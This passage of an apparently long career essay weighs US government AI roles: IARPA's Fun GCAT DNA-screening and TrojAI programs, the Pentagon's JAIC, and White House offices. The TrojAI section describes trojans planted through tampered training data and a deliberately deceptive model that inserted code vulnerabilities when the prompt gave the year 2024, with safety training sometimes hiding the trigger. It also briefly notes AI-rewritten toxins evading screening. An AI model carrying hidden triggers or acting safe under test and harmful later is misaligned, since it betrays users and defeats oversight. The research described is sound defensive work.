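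IARPA pays national laboratories and similar institutions to check whether the teams' tools perform as well as the teams report, as Berkeley Lab's *Natural or Not* (2023) explains. Matheny thought these institutions would tell the truth because their funding was secure enough that they could risk annoying the government. Every year the agency reviews the results and usually stops funding teams that are falling behind.

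Whole programs can fail too. Researchers had proposed that the hormone oxytocin had a central role in trust between people, and IARPA's TRUST program found that it did not. Matheny was proud that IARPA published results like this, and said that if every program succeeded, the agency would be choosing problems that were too easy or fooling itself.

The incentives are weaker elsewhere. Matheny said managers get very little training and are judged mainly on whether they get a program approved. The outside testers check whether the technology works, but agencies rarely ask them to work out how an enemy would counter or use it.

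Matheny said he had routinely underestimated how hard it was to get agencies to use technologies that had passed their tests. IARPA hired a chief of technology transition, whose team tripled the number of handovers, and it looked for junior officers who would spread a new tool among their colleagues. Thousands of intelligence analysts used tools from IARPA's forecasting research to pool their predictions. By the time of the Statecraft interview, Matheny knew of no similar effort still running in the US agencies, though British intelligence had started its own. He said analysts liked the tools, but managers had little reason to keep paying for them.

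IARPA managers leave after three to five years and DARPA managers after six at most, often before their programs end. Fisher designed HACMS, an $80 million DARPA program that used mathematical proofs to build software that is hard to hack, but she ran only the first half. In 2017, three years after she left, professional hackers tried to disrupt a helicopter in flight. DARPA had given them full control of one section of the helicopter's mission computer, but they could not break out of that section. Managers probably have the most influence at the start, when they choose the problem, the tests and the teams.

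### Fun GCAT and the screening of DNA orders

Matheny's main example in 2017 was a DNA-screening program called Functional Genomic and Computational Assessment of Threats, or Fun GCAT. Many companies that sell custom DNA to laboratories check whether an order contains part of a dangerous organism. The usual method compared the order with lists of known threats. According to IARPA's *Fun GCAT*, that method did not account for what a sequence does, could not handle short or heavily engineered pieces, and often required an expert to interpret the result.

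John Julias, a biologist, was the program manager. He wanted software that could identify where a sequence came from, what it did and how dangerous it was. IARPA published the call for proposals, *Functional Genomic and Computational Assessment of Threats (Fun GCAT)* (2016), on 22 September 2016 and gave researchers until 8 November to respond. The call listed planned dates of April 2017 to October 2020, but the program ran from June 2017 to September 2022.

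Battelle, Harvard, Signature Science, SRI International and Virginia Tech led the research teams. Six other organizations did the testing, including three national laboratories and the Army's infectious-disease institute.

Matheny said Julias had more than $50 million and spent a quarter of program money on testing and evaluation. A budget of exactly $50 million would leave $37.5 million for research, or $7.5 million per lead team if they shared it equally. The teams started with less. Signature Science, which had five partner organizations, received a first contract worth $2.9 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *Signature Science-led team wins IARPA Fun GCAT contract*. It later won money for a second phase.

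One result was SeqScreen, a free tool (Balaji, Kille and colleagues, 2022). Biologists first labeled known proteins using 32 categories of harmful function, such as damaging an organ or defeating antibodies. The developers used these examples to train three machine-learning models, then combined the models' votes to predict the functions of other proteins. SeqScreen compares each new DNA sequence with known proteins and gives it the labels of those it most resembles.

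The developers had to balance missed threats against false alarms. One of their models found 69% of the harmful functions in the test data, and 88% of its warnings were correct. Another found 88% of the harmful functions, but only 73% of its warnings were correct. If a DNA supplier misses a threat, the result could be a catastrophe, while each false alarm means paying someone to investigate a harmless customer.

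Palya and Nelson (2026), in *ADAPT*, credit Fun GCAT with three screening tools and with a network of experts who still work on common standards. They also say it allowed official guidance to shorten the stretches of DNA being checked from 200 letters to 50. The shorter length matters because someone could split a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them separately.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later ran a blind test of six screening tools on 999 pieces of DNA. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) report in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence* that every tool caught at least 95% of the dangerous pieces. Two of the tools, SeqScreen and FAST-NA, came out of Fun GCAT, and Battelle, one of the program's lead contractors, made a third.

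The other three tools appeared after Fun GCAT ended, and they also passed. Industry and nonprofits might therefore have built adequate screening without IARPA, only later. But the program may deserve some credit for the newer tools too, since their developers may have learned from the experts and guidance it helped produce. Either way, its clearest contribution is that adequate screening arrived years sooner.

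The NIST test was also fairly easy, because the dangerous pieces came from known, regulated bacteria and viruses. Palya and Nelson argue that the field still has no workable definition of a dangerous sequence and can't reliably detect harmful functions in unfamiliar sequences. They cite experiments in which researchers used AI to rewrite known toxins so that screening missed them. The weakest screening tool at first caught 31% of the versions most likely to work, but caught 99% after its developers changed it. Palya and Nelson want a five-year successor costing $65 million to $80 million.

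### TrojAI and hidden triggers in AI models

TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, was closer to the concerns of people worried about advanced AI. A trojan is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in an AI model, usually by tampering with its training data. The model works normally until its input contains a particular trigger. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

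IARPA invited proposals in May 2019 and started the program the following year. ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the research teams. The teams received finished models and had to decide which contained trojans, without relying on the original training data. IARPA chose this setup because government agencies and companies often use models that somebody else trained.

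The competition ran in rounds. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) explains that each team submitted detection software, which the testers ran on models the team had never seen. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard that outside researchers could also enter. In the third round, announced in TrojAI's *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020), the software had 36 hours to examine 288 models, an average of seven and a half minutes each. Half of the models had trojans, so guessing would be right about half the time.

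After the first round, TrojAI (2020) reported that several teams had met the success criteria on a new set of models. Later rounds covered language, object detection, game-playing agents and cybersecurity. IARPA had planned a two-year effort, but in 2022 it extended the program and asked the teams to remove trojans as well as find them.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways of finding a trojan. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model. It is quick and needs little computing power, but it is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backward to reconstruct the input that sets off the bad behavior. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the competition.

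The teams also found that ordinary models pick up trojan-like weaknesses by accident. A model that has only seen cows on grass may treat the grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that. Methods that worked on images often failed on text until the teams substantially reworked them. Nobody found a way to remove a trojan completely and be sure it was gone.

TrojAI's biggest disappointment was its work on large language models. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) quoted Kristopher Reese, by then the program's manager, as saying the teams were "proving that this is not an unsolvable problem". Two years later, he and his coauthors called language models an unsolved security challenge. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the direction of a conversation.

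They also review experiments on models that researchers had trained to deceive. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and one form of that training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers better, which hid the problem. People worried about advanced AI would most like to catch models that pass their tests and misbehave later, but TrojAI ended without a dependable way to do so.

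TrojAI helped create a research field. Its teams produced more than 150 publications, Reese told SIGNAL Media, and outside researchers still use its data. Few people were working on the problem when IARPA designed the program in 2019, which supports the advisers' argument for starting early. But IARPA could not foresee which models would matter. The teams began work on large language models only after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023, and an early test round on large language models dates from April 2024.

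### IARPA in White House policy

IARPA also gave its leaders a chance to work on policy. Matheny said in 2017 that the agency had led White House groups on the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, advised the National Security Council and co-led the White House strategy for AI research and development. That strategy covered research priorities across the government, so it may have affected far more spending than IARPA's own programs.

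This is Matheny's own account, and he did not say what IARPA changed in the strategy. He was also the agency's director by the time he gave it, so his access is a poor guide to what a new program manager would have. Still, the 2019 committee structure made officials with AI research budgets responsible for carrying out White House plans, so running an AI program could plausibly bring someone into those discussions.

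### How many people could get the job

The advice to become a program manager suited very few people. In December 2020, IARPA's *Our Program Managers* listed only 15 people, 12 of them with the title "Dr." Their fields ranged from batteries and antennas to linguistics and underwater vehicles. Only Jeff Alstott, who was then running TrojAI, listed artificial intelligence as a research area, although two others listed machine learning.

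With 15 managers serving three to five years each, IARPA would have three to five openings a year. If three of the 15 posts suited a specialist in AI, one would open every year or two. DARPA, with about 100 managers and a six-year limit, must fill at least 16 or 17 posts a year, or about 25 if the average stay is four years, but those posts cover every field of defense research. 80,000 Hours saw room for hundreds of people across AI policy, and these two agencies could have taken only a few of them.

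Candidates need an original research idea and the standing to persuade a skeptical panel, which few people have soon after graduate school. IARPA also requires a higher level of security clearance than many DARPA managers need. An established academic gives up little by trying the job at DARPA, because a university can lend a professor to the agency. Fisher kept her tenure at Tufts, which paid her salary and was reimbursed by DARPA. Professors on loan can also spend one day a week at their universities.

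Both agencies have to satisfy customers. IARPA works for the 18 US intelligence agencies, and a proposed program has to improve the information or judgment available to American decision-makers. TrojAI met this requirement because those agencies were starting to depend on AI. Someone who wanted to study cooperation between rival AI developers would have to present it as an intelligence problem, and might end up with a narrower program than they intended. Matheny was able to pursue his forecasting research partly because senior intelligence officials were willing to protect it.

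A more serious objection, for people who fear an AI race, is that the agencies exist to give the United States an advantage over its rivals. The 2020 list that includes TrojAI also includes managers working on face recognition and machine translation. A talented manager might speed up capabilities like these, or lead other countries to think they are falling behind. Even defensive work can be risky. Palya and Nelson warn that a catalog of harmful genetic functions, which their proposed program would need, could help an attacker.

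Matheny's misuse questions were meant to catch such problems. They depended on a director who cared about the answers, and they are not in the list IARPA gave applicants in 2025. The agency may still ask them internally. An applicant worried about speeding up AI would be wise to find out before accepting a job.

### Starting as a SETA contractor

People who aren't ready to run a program can support a program manager as a systems engineering and technical assistance (SETA) contractor, employed by a private company. Fisher said each DARPA manager has a team of these contractors, with a mix of technical and administrative experience, and singled them out as especially helpful.

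Contractors can do substantial work. Taylor Kulp-McDowall, whose title was "Technical SETA", is the second author of TrojAI's final report, after the program manager. A contractor in that position can learn how a manager designs tests, judges a team's progress and defends a budget. This is useful preparation for the manager's job, which comes with almost no training. There are also more contractor jobs than manager jobs.

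The contractor has much less power, though. Government employees sit on the panels that choose research teams, and the manager decides whether to follow a contractor's advice. A new manager may also have different priorities. SETA work is therefore best for a young scientist who wants to learn how the agencies operate and develop an idea for a program. It doesn't lead automatically to a manager's job, and someone with a strong research record may do better applying for that job directly.

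### IARPA in 2026

IARPA still belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. In May 2026, ODNI advertised for a deputy director of IARPA, at a salary of $151,661. Applicants needed a doctorate in a technical field and a record of senior leadership in government. ODNI described IARPA as an independent activity aligned with its Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies, which deals with disruptive technologies, supply chains and US competitiveness. This alignment may help people who propose AI research, but it could also favor programs expected to give the US an advantage over China.

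The advertisement shows that IARPA was hiring for a senior post, a deputy whose duties include recruiting program managers. In March 2026, IARPA's website still described the program manager's job. Neither the advertisement nor the website proves that a program manager's post was open. IARPA has no published budget for 2026, so applicants can't easily judge how many new programs it could afford.

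Programs are also slow to start. After Julias had designed Fun GCAT and won approval for it, another nine months or so passed between the call for proposals and the program's start. Someone who applied at the end of 2026 would also need a clearance, and their research teams might not begin work until 2028 or later. If AI can replace the best human AI researchers by then, a conventional program could be out of date before its first test. IARPA has quicker options, including 12-month "seedling" studies and prize contests that need no contracts. In 2018, Matheny said that groups of hobbyists had sometimes beaten a major defense contractor in these contests for about a hundredth of the price.

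## Joining the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

Research programs at IARPA and DARPA can take years to produce anything an agency will use. The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to put existing AI to use much sooner, and it had jobs for people with no research program to propose. It was the only government office in 80,000 Hours' 2021 career review devoted entirely to AI, so it was an obvious target for readers. Joining was also risky, because the JAIC changed direction several times and disappeared as a separate office after about four years.

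### Why the Pentagon created it

The idea for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers from companies, universities and nonprofits. According to *JAIC*, a summary by the AI policy research center GovAI, the board called in October 2016 for a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research.

Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed the memo founding the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) on 27 June 2018. The law firm Covington (2018) reported that the center was meant to deliver AI tools faster, spread their use across the department and coordinate the department's AI projects. The JAIC answered to the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy. According to Military Times (2018), the Pentagon wanted the first large projects under way within 90 days and planned for the JAIC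 to take over Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage.

The JAIC's first director, Lieutenant General John Shanahan, had run Project Maven. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Shanahan (2019) told senators that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI threatened to erode American advantages. DARPA would keep looking for the next generation of AI while the JAIC put current technology into service.

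### Budget, staff and directors

The budgets below come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The staff numbers come from JAIC's *A Timeline of Transformation*. Fiscal years start in October.

| Fiscal year | Budget | Staff | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $89 million | About 30 at the end of 2018, more than 90 by summer 2019 | John Shanahan |
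| 2020 | $242.5 million | 143 at the end of 2019, more than 200 by July 2020 | Shanahan until June 2020, then Nand Mulchandani (acting) |
| 2021 | $278.2 million | No figure | Lieutenant General Michael Groen, from October 2020 |

This growth was hard to foresee in early 2019. In the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), the Pentagon planned to give the JAIC $208.8 million for research and development in fiscal 2020, then only $34.1 million a year through 2024, a cut of 84%. Research and development was only part of the JAIC's budget, and the total rose in 2021, but applicants who read the plan had reason to wonder how long the office would last.

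With 200 people and $242.5 million, the JAIC had about $1.2 million per staff member, compared with roughly $35 million for each DARPA program manager. Contractors did much of the building, so the staff's influence came largely from choosing projects, writing requirements and deciding whether the results were good enough.

### From wildfires to warfighting

The JAIC began with projects that had little to do with combat. One predicted maintenance problems in H-60 helicopters. General Shanahan chose it because there was enough data to train the software and the savings would be measurable. Another mapped wildfires and disaster damage. By mid-2020 the JAIC had delivered an engine-health model to Special Operations Command and, by its own count, put into use 19 AI models for cyber defense and related work. During the pandemic it built a tool to predict supply shortages. This record doesn't show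 how much the tools helped the people who received them.

The pilots were also supposed to produce data and software that other units could reuse. The JAIC wanted to offer these through a shared platform, the Joint Common Foundation, where military teams could build and test AI without starting from nothing. In August 2020 the Pentagon awarded a four-year order worth $106 million to design and build the platform, according to the JAIC's review of that year.

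FedScoop reported around the end of 2020 that the vast majority of the JAIC's budget was going to its "Joint Warfighting" work. General Shanahan had given some warning of this shift in his March 2019 testimony, when he mentioned plans for a large project aimed at operations against major military rivals. Someone who joined that summer to help firefighters could still have been surprised by how completely the priorities changed.

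The JAIC's priorities soon changed again. In February 2021, Munoz (2021) reported that it was shifting its attention from warfighting projects to the data and tools that the armed services needed to build their own AI. GAO likewise described a move from making AI products to providing technical services, help with purchasing, and advice. This change might have disappointed engineers who liked building things but appealed to people interested in department-wide standards.

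### Ethics principles and testing

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, after the Defense Innovation Board had proposed a set and the JAIC had contributed to the discussion. They require that AI be:

- **Responsible:** people use judgment and remain accountable for the system.
- **Equitable:** developers try to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology, and its methods and data are open to audit.
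- **Reliable:** the system has defined uses, and the department tests it for safety and effectiveness in those uses.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

The last two are closest to the concerns of people worried about advanced AI. General Shanahan had also told senators that the JAIC cared about "both short-term and long-term AI safety". The phrase echoed the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, as an interview about the strategy on the podcast Eye on AI shows.

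The JAIC was responsible for putting the principles into practice. Alka Patel, its head of AI ethics policy, launched a department-wide subcommittee on responsible AI and a training course for 15 JAIC employees. The employees met for nine weeks to work through cases and discuss what the principles meant for their jobs, and were then supposed to teach their colleagues. A separate team worked on a testing framework.

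This was a real but small opening for someone interested in AI safety. The trainees were 15 of a staff of 200, and training people to apply a principle gives far less control than the power to hold back a system that violates it.

### What civilians could do there and how they got in

Policy staff could work on ethics, strategy or relations with allies. In September 2020, for example, the JAIC brought together defense officials from 13 nations to compare their approaches to military AI, including ethics. General Shanahan said the technical skills the Pentagon lacked most were data science, data engineering, machine learning and product management. The JAIC also needed people to test and buy systems.

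The most detailed account of the JAIC's hiring comes from the research organization RAND. In *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) found that the first staff were mainly military officers on six-month loans from their services. At the time of RAND's interviews, the JAIC expected 70% of its personnel to turn over. It had obtained 75 permanent posts for fiscal 2020, 59 of them for civilians. The next group of officers on loan would stay for a year.

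Many people applied for policy jobs and few for technical ones, so the JAIC could probably find a capable substitute for a policy generalist who turned it down, but may not have found one for a good machine-learning engineer or tester. By the career advice's argument about replacements, the case for joining was therefore strongest for technical people, even though much of the advice was about policy careers.

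Finding a suitable job took some persistence because the Pentagon had no occupational category for AI. Its AI specialists worked under titles such as operations researcher, program analyst and engineer. Managers often found civilian recruits through personal contacts, especially for the research laboratories. They complained that hiring was slow and that they could not match company salaries, but most thought the mission and the interesting problems would attract people. Officials hoped that the Cyber Excepted Service, a personnel system with more flexible hiring rules, would help. New employees could wait a long time for a security clearance before they saw the data they needed.

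### Coordination without control

Breaking Defense (2018) reported that the JAIC would oversee almost all of the Pentagon's AI efforts, except projects under $15 million. General Shanahan described a weaker role, in which the armed services had to coordinate larger projects with the JAIC, but the JAIC would not control the money or the work.

Congress ordered an assessment of the Pentagon's readiness for AI, and the JAIC asked RAND to carry it out. Between April and August 2019, Tarraf and colleagues held 59 interview sessions at the Defense Department and nine elsewhere in the federal government. They also did 25 interviews in industry and nine in universities, along with six historical case studies.

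They concluded that the JAIC lacked the authority to do its job. It could not direct the services' investments or stop a project that conflicted with the Pentagon's strategy. In effect, it could only keep a list of AI projects, and even that was difficult because nobody had settled what counted as one. Officials also disagreed about whether the JAIC should be a powerful agency or a small center of expertise with a few specific tasks.

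Tarraf and colleagues proposed two ways to strengthen the JAIC. One would probably have required action by Congress. The other, as Breaking Defense (2019) explained, was a council of the military services' AI chiefs that the JAIC's director would chair but not control. Tarraf and colleagues also wanted a five-year plan with measurable goals.

The JAIC paid for the study, so its recommendation to give the center more power deserves some suspicion. But the central finding matches General Shanahan's testimony, and Federal News Network reported that the Pentagon did not dispute the results.

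GAO reached a related conclusion in March 2022 after comparing nine Pentagon AI strategies and plans with a standard list of what a strategy should contain. None fully covered the resources needed or the risks of adopting AI. GAO also surveyed 61 officials from 39 organizations about how well they worked together, and 54 replied. The JAIC's initial inventory of AI projects, given to Congress in April 2021, left out classified work, and the Pentagon had no overall plan for completing the inventory. Officials were still writing the rules on who was responsible for what. The Pentagon accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations.

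Almost four years after its creation, the office in charge of coordinating military AI still had no complete list of the military's AI projects. A junior employee there might have learned a great deal about what the Pentagon was doing, but to influence it, they would usually have had to persuade a military service that was free to refuse.

### A direct line to the deputy secretary, then a merger

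Congress gave the JAIC more standing in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. For two years, its director would report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official, instead of through the chief information officer. The act also let the JAIC sign up to $75 million in new contracts of its own through fiscal 2025. That averages $15 million a year over five years, or about 5% of the JAIC's 2021 budget. The JAIC would still have depended on other agencies for most of its purchases.

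Reporting directly to the deputy secretary mattered more, because the deputy secretary can settle disputes between the military services. But on 8 December 2021, less than a year after the act became law, the deputy secretary ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). It took over the JAIC's place in the hierarchy and brought in the Pentagon's chief data officer and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists. The CDAO began work in February 2022, and the Pentagon planned to close the JAIC formally by the end of September.

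This was less disruptive for employees than it might appear. JAIC officials told GAO that the December order changed reporting lines, and much of the work on data, testing and shared tools still needed doing. People with those skills could still find a place to use them. People whose influence depended on knowing the JAIC's director or running one of its projects had more to lose.

The Pentagon's AI staffing problems continued after the JAIC closed. GAO noted in a later workforce review that the Pentagon had made AI expertise a priority in 2018. Yet Defense One (2023) reported GAO's finding that the department had still not put anyone in charge of the remaining steps to define and identify its AI staff. It had written descriptions of AI jobs but had not entered them in its personnel databases. As a result, the Pentagon could not reliably identify its AI specialists, a problem RAND had described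 four years earlier.

In August 2025 the Pentagon placed the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, so it no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. The move brought it closer to DARPA and the department's other technologists, but further from the official best able to overrule the military services. The responsible-AI work had always depended on such backing because Patel's team promoted principles it had little power to enforce. For an applicant in 2026, a responsible-AI post at the CDAO may not offer the access that the JAIC's director gained in 2021.

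### The Secretary's office and the Office of Net Assessment

The 2021 career review listed the JAIC alongside the Office of the Secretary of Defense, although the JAIC was part of that office. The office is the large, mostly civilian headquarters staff that sets policy, plans budgets and oversees the military services. Recommending it as a whole is somewhat vague, because the work depends so much on the particular team.

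Brundage's pick within the Pentagon, the office of the under secretary for policy, was a good choice. In January 2023 the department revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Certain weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. A policy official working on the directive could affect every service at once, which the JAIC's staff could rarely do.

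The Office of Net Assessment had a small staff that compared the long-term military strengths of the United States and its rivals, and commissioned outside research. It ran no weapons programs and issued no rules, so its influence came from its analysis. If the defense secretary read that analysis, the office was probably a better fit than the JAIC for someone who wanted to think about how advanced AI might change war in 20 years.

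That dependence on the secretary left the office vulnerable. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it around the department's current priorities. The office had existed for more than 50 years and had seemed much more secure than the JAIC. A secretary can less easily eliminate the need for someone to write weapons policy or run the Pentagon's data systems.

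### The arms-race objection

One objection to joining the JAIC out of fear of an AI race was that the Pentagon had created the office partly to win one. When it opened, experts told Breaking Defense that its coordinating role was crucial to an "emerging AI arms race" with Russia and China. The JAIC's later concentration on warfighting strengthened this objection, as did Project Maven. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing their company's part in Maven, and Google withdrew. However, a trade article reposted by SDQuébec reports that Google later took JAIC contracts for health and other projects.

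80,000 Hours recognized this problem and told readers to take care not to worsen a race by accident. It cited the security scholar Ben Buchanan's point that a country that decides not to race must still convince its rivals, who may misread its actions. The JAIC is a good example, because rivals could hear its director promise to deliver AI quickly but could not check how carefully his staff tested it.

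Brundage left open whether autonomous weapons would be good or bad overall. More precise weapons might kill fewer civilians and put fewer soldiers at risk, but they might also make leaders more willing to go to war, cause accidents or set off an arms race. Trying to ban them could push development toward less responsible groups. Helen Toner, who helped set up CSET, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that it was premature to talk about an AI arms race.

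The usual argument for taking such a job is that the Pentagon will adopt AI anyway, so it is better to have people there who care about safety. RAND's interviews support part of this. In 16 of them, technical experts agreed that nobody had reliable methods for testing AI systems, and that existing methods could not guarantee performance where lives were at stake. All eight interviewees asked about deliberate attacks on AI systems called them a serious problem with no clear technical solution. Only one interviewee wanted the Pentagon to take more risks with AI whose safety it could not guarantee. A good tester would have had plenty of work, and it seems that people would have been fairly receptive to their concerns.

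It is much harder to show that such people restrained anything. The JAIC's published reviews of its first years describe principles, committees and training, but no system that ethics or testing staff delayed, redesigned or stopped, though some cases may be classified. GAO found that six of the nine Pentagon AI strategies and plans fully covered ethical values, while none fully covered risk, which suggests that the principles were easier to write into documents than to apply to decisions. The JAIC's leaders also had limited patience with hesitation. In January 2020 General Shanahan complained that ethical debates had "immobilized" some NATO allies.

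Better testing can also speed up the use of weapons. RAND recommended more testing partly because the Pentagon could not deploy AI widely in combat without it. If better tests halve the accidents per use, but commanders then trust a system enough to use it three times as often, total accidents rise by 50%. If use less than doubles, total accidents fall. The outcome depends on how willing commanders already were to use untested systems, which the JAIC's record doesn't settle.

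Technical recruits on weapons projects had a more direct effect. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (February 2022), a separate audit of AI for weapons, listed a shortage of skilled staff, slow purchasing and a lack of usable data among the obstacles. A talented engineer who joined such a project would have eased the staff shortage and probably helped the weapon arrive sooner, regardless of their views on arms races.

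There is no good evidence that the JAIC made China or Russia move faster. Both were already investing in military AI when it opened, and because it could not direct the American services' spending, it was unlikely to have much effect on China's. That lack of authority also limited the good that its safety staff could do. On the available record, the strongest case for a worried applicant to join was for a job in testing or weapons policy, where success meant setting conditions on the use of AI. The case for building warfighting tools in the hope of gaining influence later was much weaker, because the work could cause harm before it brought any influence, and it might never bring any.

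## Working in the White House and the science agencies

The JAIC struggled because it had to coordinate military services it did not control. White House offices have a similar problem with the rest of the government, but working close to the president gives them other ways to get agencies to act. According to 80,000 Hours, about 2,000 people work in the Executive Office of the President, across more than 20 offices. The civilian science agencies are further from the president but have their own grant money or technical staff.

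### What each office can and cannot do

OSTP has little formal authority, as Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office* notes. Its staff can propose a program, look for agencies to fund it and ask the president to announce it. They don't control the agencies' research budgets, and they can't order a company to test its models.

NSC staff run the process by which departments settle their differences on security policy. Tom Kalil, who worked in the White House for 16 years under Presidents Clinton and Obama, described this process in *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Officials from the departments first meet in a working group. If they can't agree and the issue is important enough, it goes to their deputy secretaries, then to the secretaries, and finally to the president. The staff who organize these meetings can influence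 which options the departments consider, but the departments carry out the decision.

OMB has the most power over agencies, because they all need money and OMB decides what goes into the president's budget request. Congress can change any amount in that request. OMB also oversees regulations and has done much to shape how agencies buy and use AI. Matheny's remark about junior staff and multibillion-dollar decisions is plausible, because someone has to review each agency's proposals before senior officials see them.

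NSF funds research, mostly at universities. Kalil contrasted it with DARPA, which ends its projects after about four years and so can spend roughly a quarter of its budget, or about $875 million of $3.5 billion, on new ones each year. NSF supports fields such as physics indefinitely, so it generally needs more money to fund something new. An NSF official who wanted a large program on AI safety would therefore need help from OMB and Congress.

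NIST, part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and develops ways to measure things. Companies can ignore its AI standards unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them. In 2025 it also housed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, including those that could lead to misuse or loss of control. The center's staff can't keep a model off the market, even if they find a problem. 80,000 Hours warns that officials in any part of government may give the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is.

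### Kalil's methods

Kalil studied political science and economics, worked on two presidential campaigns, and then entered the White House in his late twenties. Under Clinton he handled technology for the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy. He had a White House business card but no budget and almost no staff, so he had to persuade people who did not report to him.

Kalil started by working out exactly what he wanted. Visitors often told him that the president should make their issue a priority, but couldn't say what the president should then do. Kalil asked people to imagine 15 minutes in the Oval Office with a president who was willing to telephone anyone, and to say whom the president should call and what he should ask for. Someone worried about AI might suggest three requests that the recipients could grant or refuse: asking NSF to fund research on detecting deception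 in AI models, OMB to find the money, and the leading companies to give researchers access.

The next step was to find the right document. Government decisions take effect through executive orders, regulations, budgets and calls for research proposals. Kalil found the person drafting the relevant document and suggested a change. He got a line into the State of the Union address, he told colleagues, by talking to the speechwriter.

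Kalil also made it easy for people to help. If he wanted his boss at OSTP, John Holdren, to win over a cabinet secretary, he drafted the email for Holdren to send. If an agency had no expert to run a project and no money to hire one, his team might offer to find someone for free, as long as the agency supplied a desk and a phone. He also let officials take the credit if they cared about it.

A date on the president's calendar was useful because it gave everyone a deadline, though it could be set before a plan was ready. In the mid-1990s Kalil gave Vice President Gore a mock-up of a web page for NetDay, a plan for volunteers to connect California's schools to the internet. Gore mistakenly thought companies had already signed up and told Clinton, who decided to announce it. Kalil and the engineer who had the idea spent a week calling in favors to get chief executives to appear. Tens of thousands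 of volunteers eventually took part.

Kalil estimated that a president's signature came about a third of the way through the work. Agencies received more orders than they could carry out, especially late in an administration, and some did the minimum. An agency that heard from the White House only once might conclude that the matter was unimportant, so his team agreed on the next step before a meeting ended and checked on it afterward. He was also wary of reports, because staff could spend a long time organizing workshops and getting a document through interagency review, then publish it and find that nothing had changed.

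Nearly all of this comes from Kalil, who has good reason to think his methods worked. He also had advantages a newcomer would lack. He had shown White House colleagues the internet in 1993, so they were more inclined to believe him about the next technology. Few junior staff can call the president's speechwriter. For someone starting out, the most useful parts of his advice are probably drafting someone else's email and following up after a meeting, because neither requires rank.

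Flynn and Todd advised people to get into government first and wait for specific proposals, but Kalil preferred recruits who already knew what they wanted to accomplish. One of them, Maya Shankar, arrived in her twenties with a plan for a team that would apply behavioral science to federal programs. She had no budget, but she recruited 20 scientists and started 60 projects with agencies. Kalil acknowledged that other managers wanted capable generalists. Even so, a candidate for a job like Shankar's would have done better with a modest, well-developed proposal than with a general concern about advanced AI.

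### How nanotechnology got its money

Kalil's best-documented success is the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which funds research on materials and devices at roughly the scale of molecules. The effort began with staff from several agencies, not with Kalil. They started meeting in November 1996 and became an official working group in September 1998, according to the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002). The group was part of the White House's National Science and Technology Council, whose roster lists Mihail Roco of NSF as chair and Kalil as White House co-chair. OMB also had a representative.

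Kalil had already worked on two computing initiatives and thought the same approach would suit nanotechnology, because agencies could fund only a fraction of the good proposals they received. He asked researchers what they might achieve with more money. They answered in units like gigapascals and bits per cubic centimeter, and he turned their answers into goals that a politician could repeat. The goals were to detect tumors too small to see, fit everything in the Library of Congress into a device as small as a sugar cube, and produce materials that were stronger than steel but much lighter.

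On 20 May 1999, OSTP announced 11 research priorities, including nanotechnology, for agencies to cover in their September budget proposals to OMB, according to the American Institute of Physics. Kalil told Karoub (2005), in *Taking some initiative in D.C.*, that he had offered the heads of the science agencies a deal: if they asked for nanotechnology money, the National Economic Council would fight for it and for larger agency budgets overall. The offer was credible because the council had a major role in the final budget decisions. OMB's director had also set aside some money for new initiatives that White House offices could propose.

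MRS Bulletin's *Clinton Administration Announces FY2001 S&T Budget Initiatives* (2000) reported that Clinton announced the nanotechnology initiative at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000, with a request of $497 million. His speechwriters then tried to cut nanotechnology from the State of the Union address to save time, but he told them to leave it in. Congress had more immediate demands to meet, such as veterans' benefits and housing. It approved $423 million of a $495 million request, or 85%, according to Nextgov's *Congress gives nod to nanotechnology* (2000).

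Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $270 million in fiscal 2000 to $464 million in 2001, an increase of 72%, according to later figures from the National Research Council. Kalil never controlled any of this money, because each agency spent its own share on projects that suited its mission.

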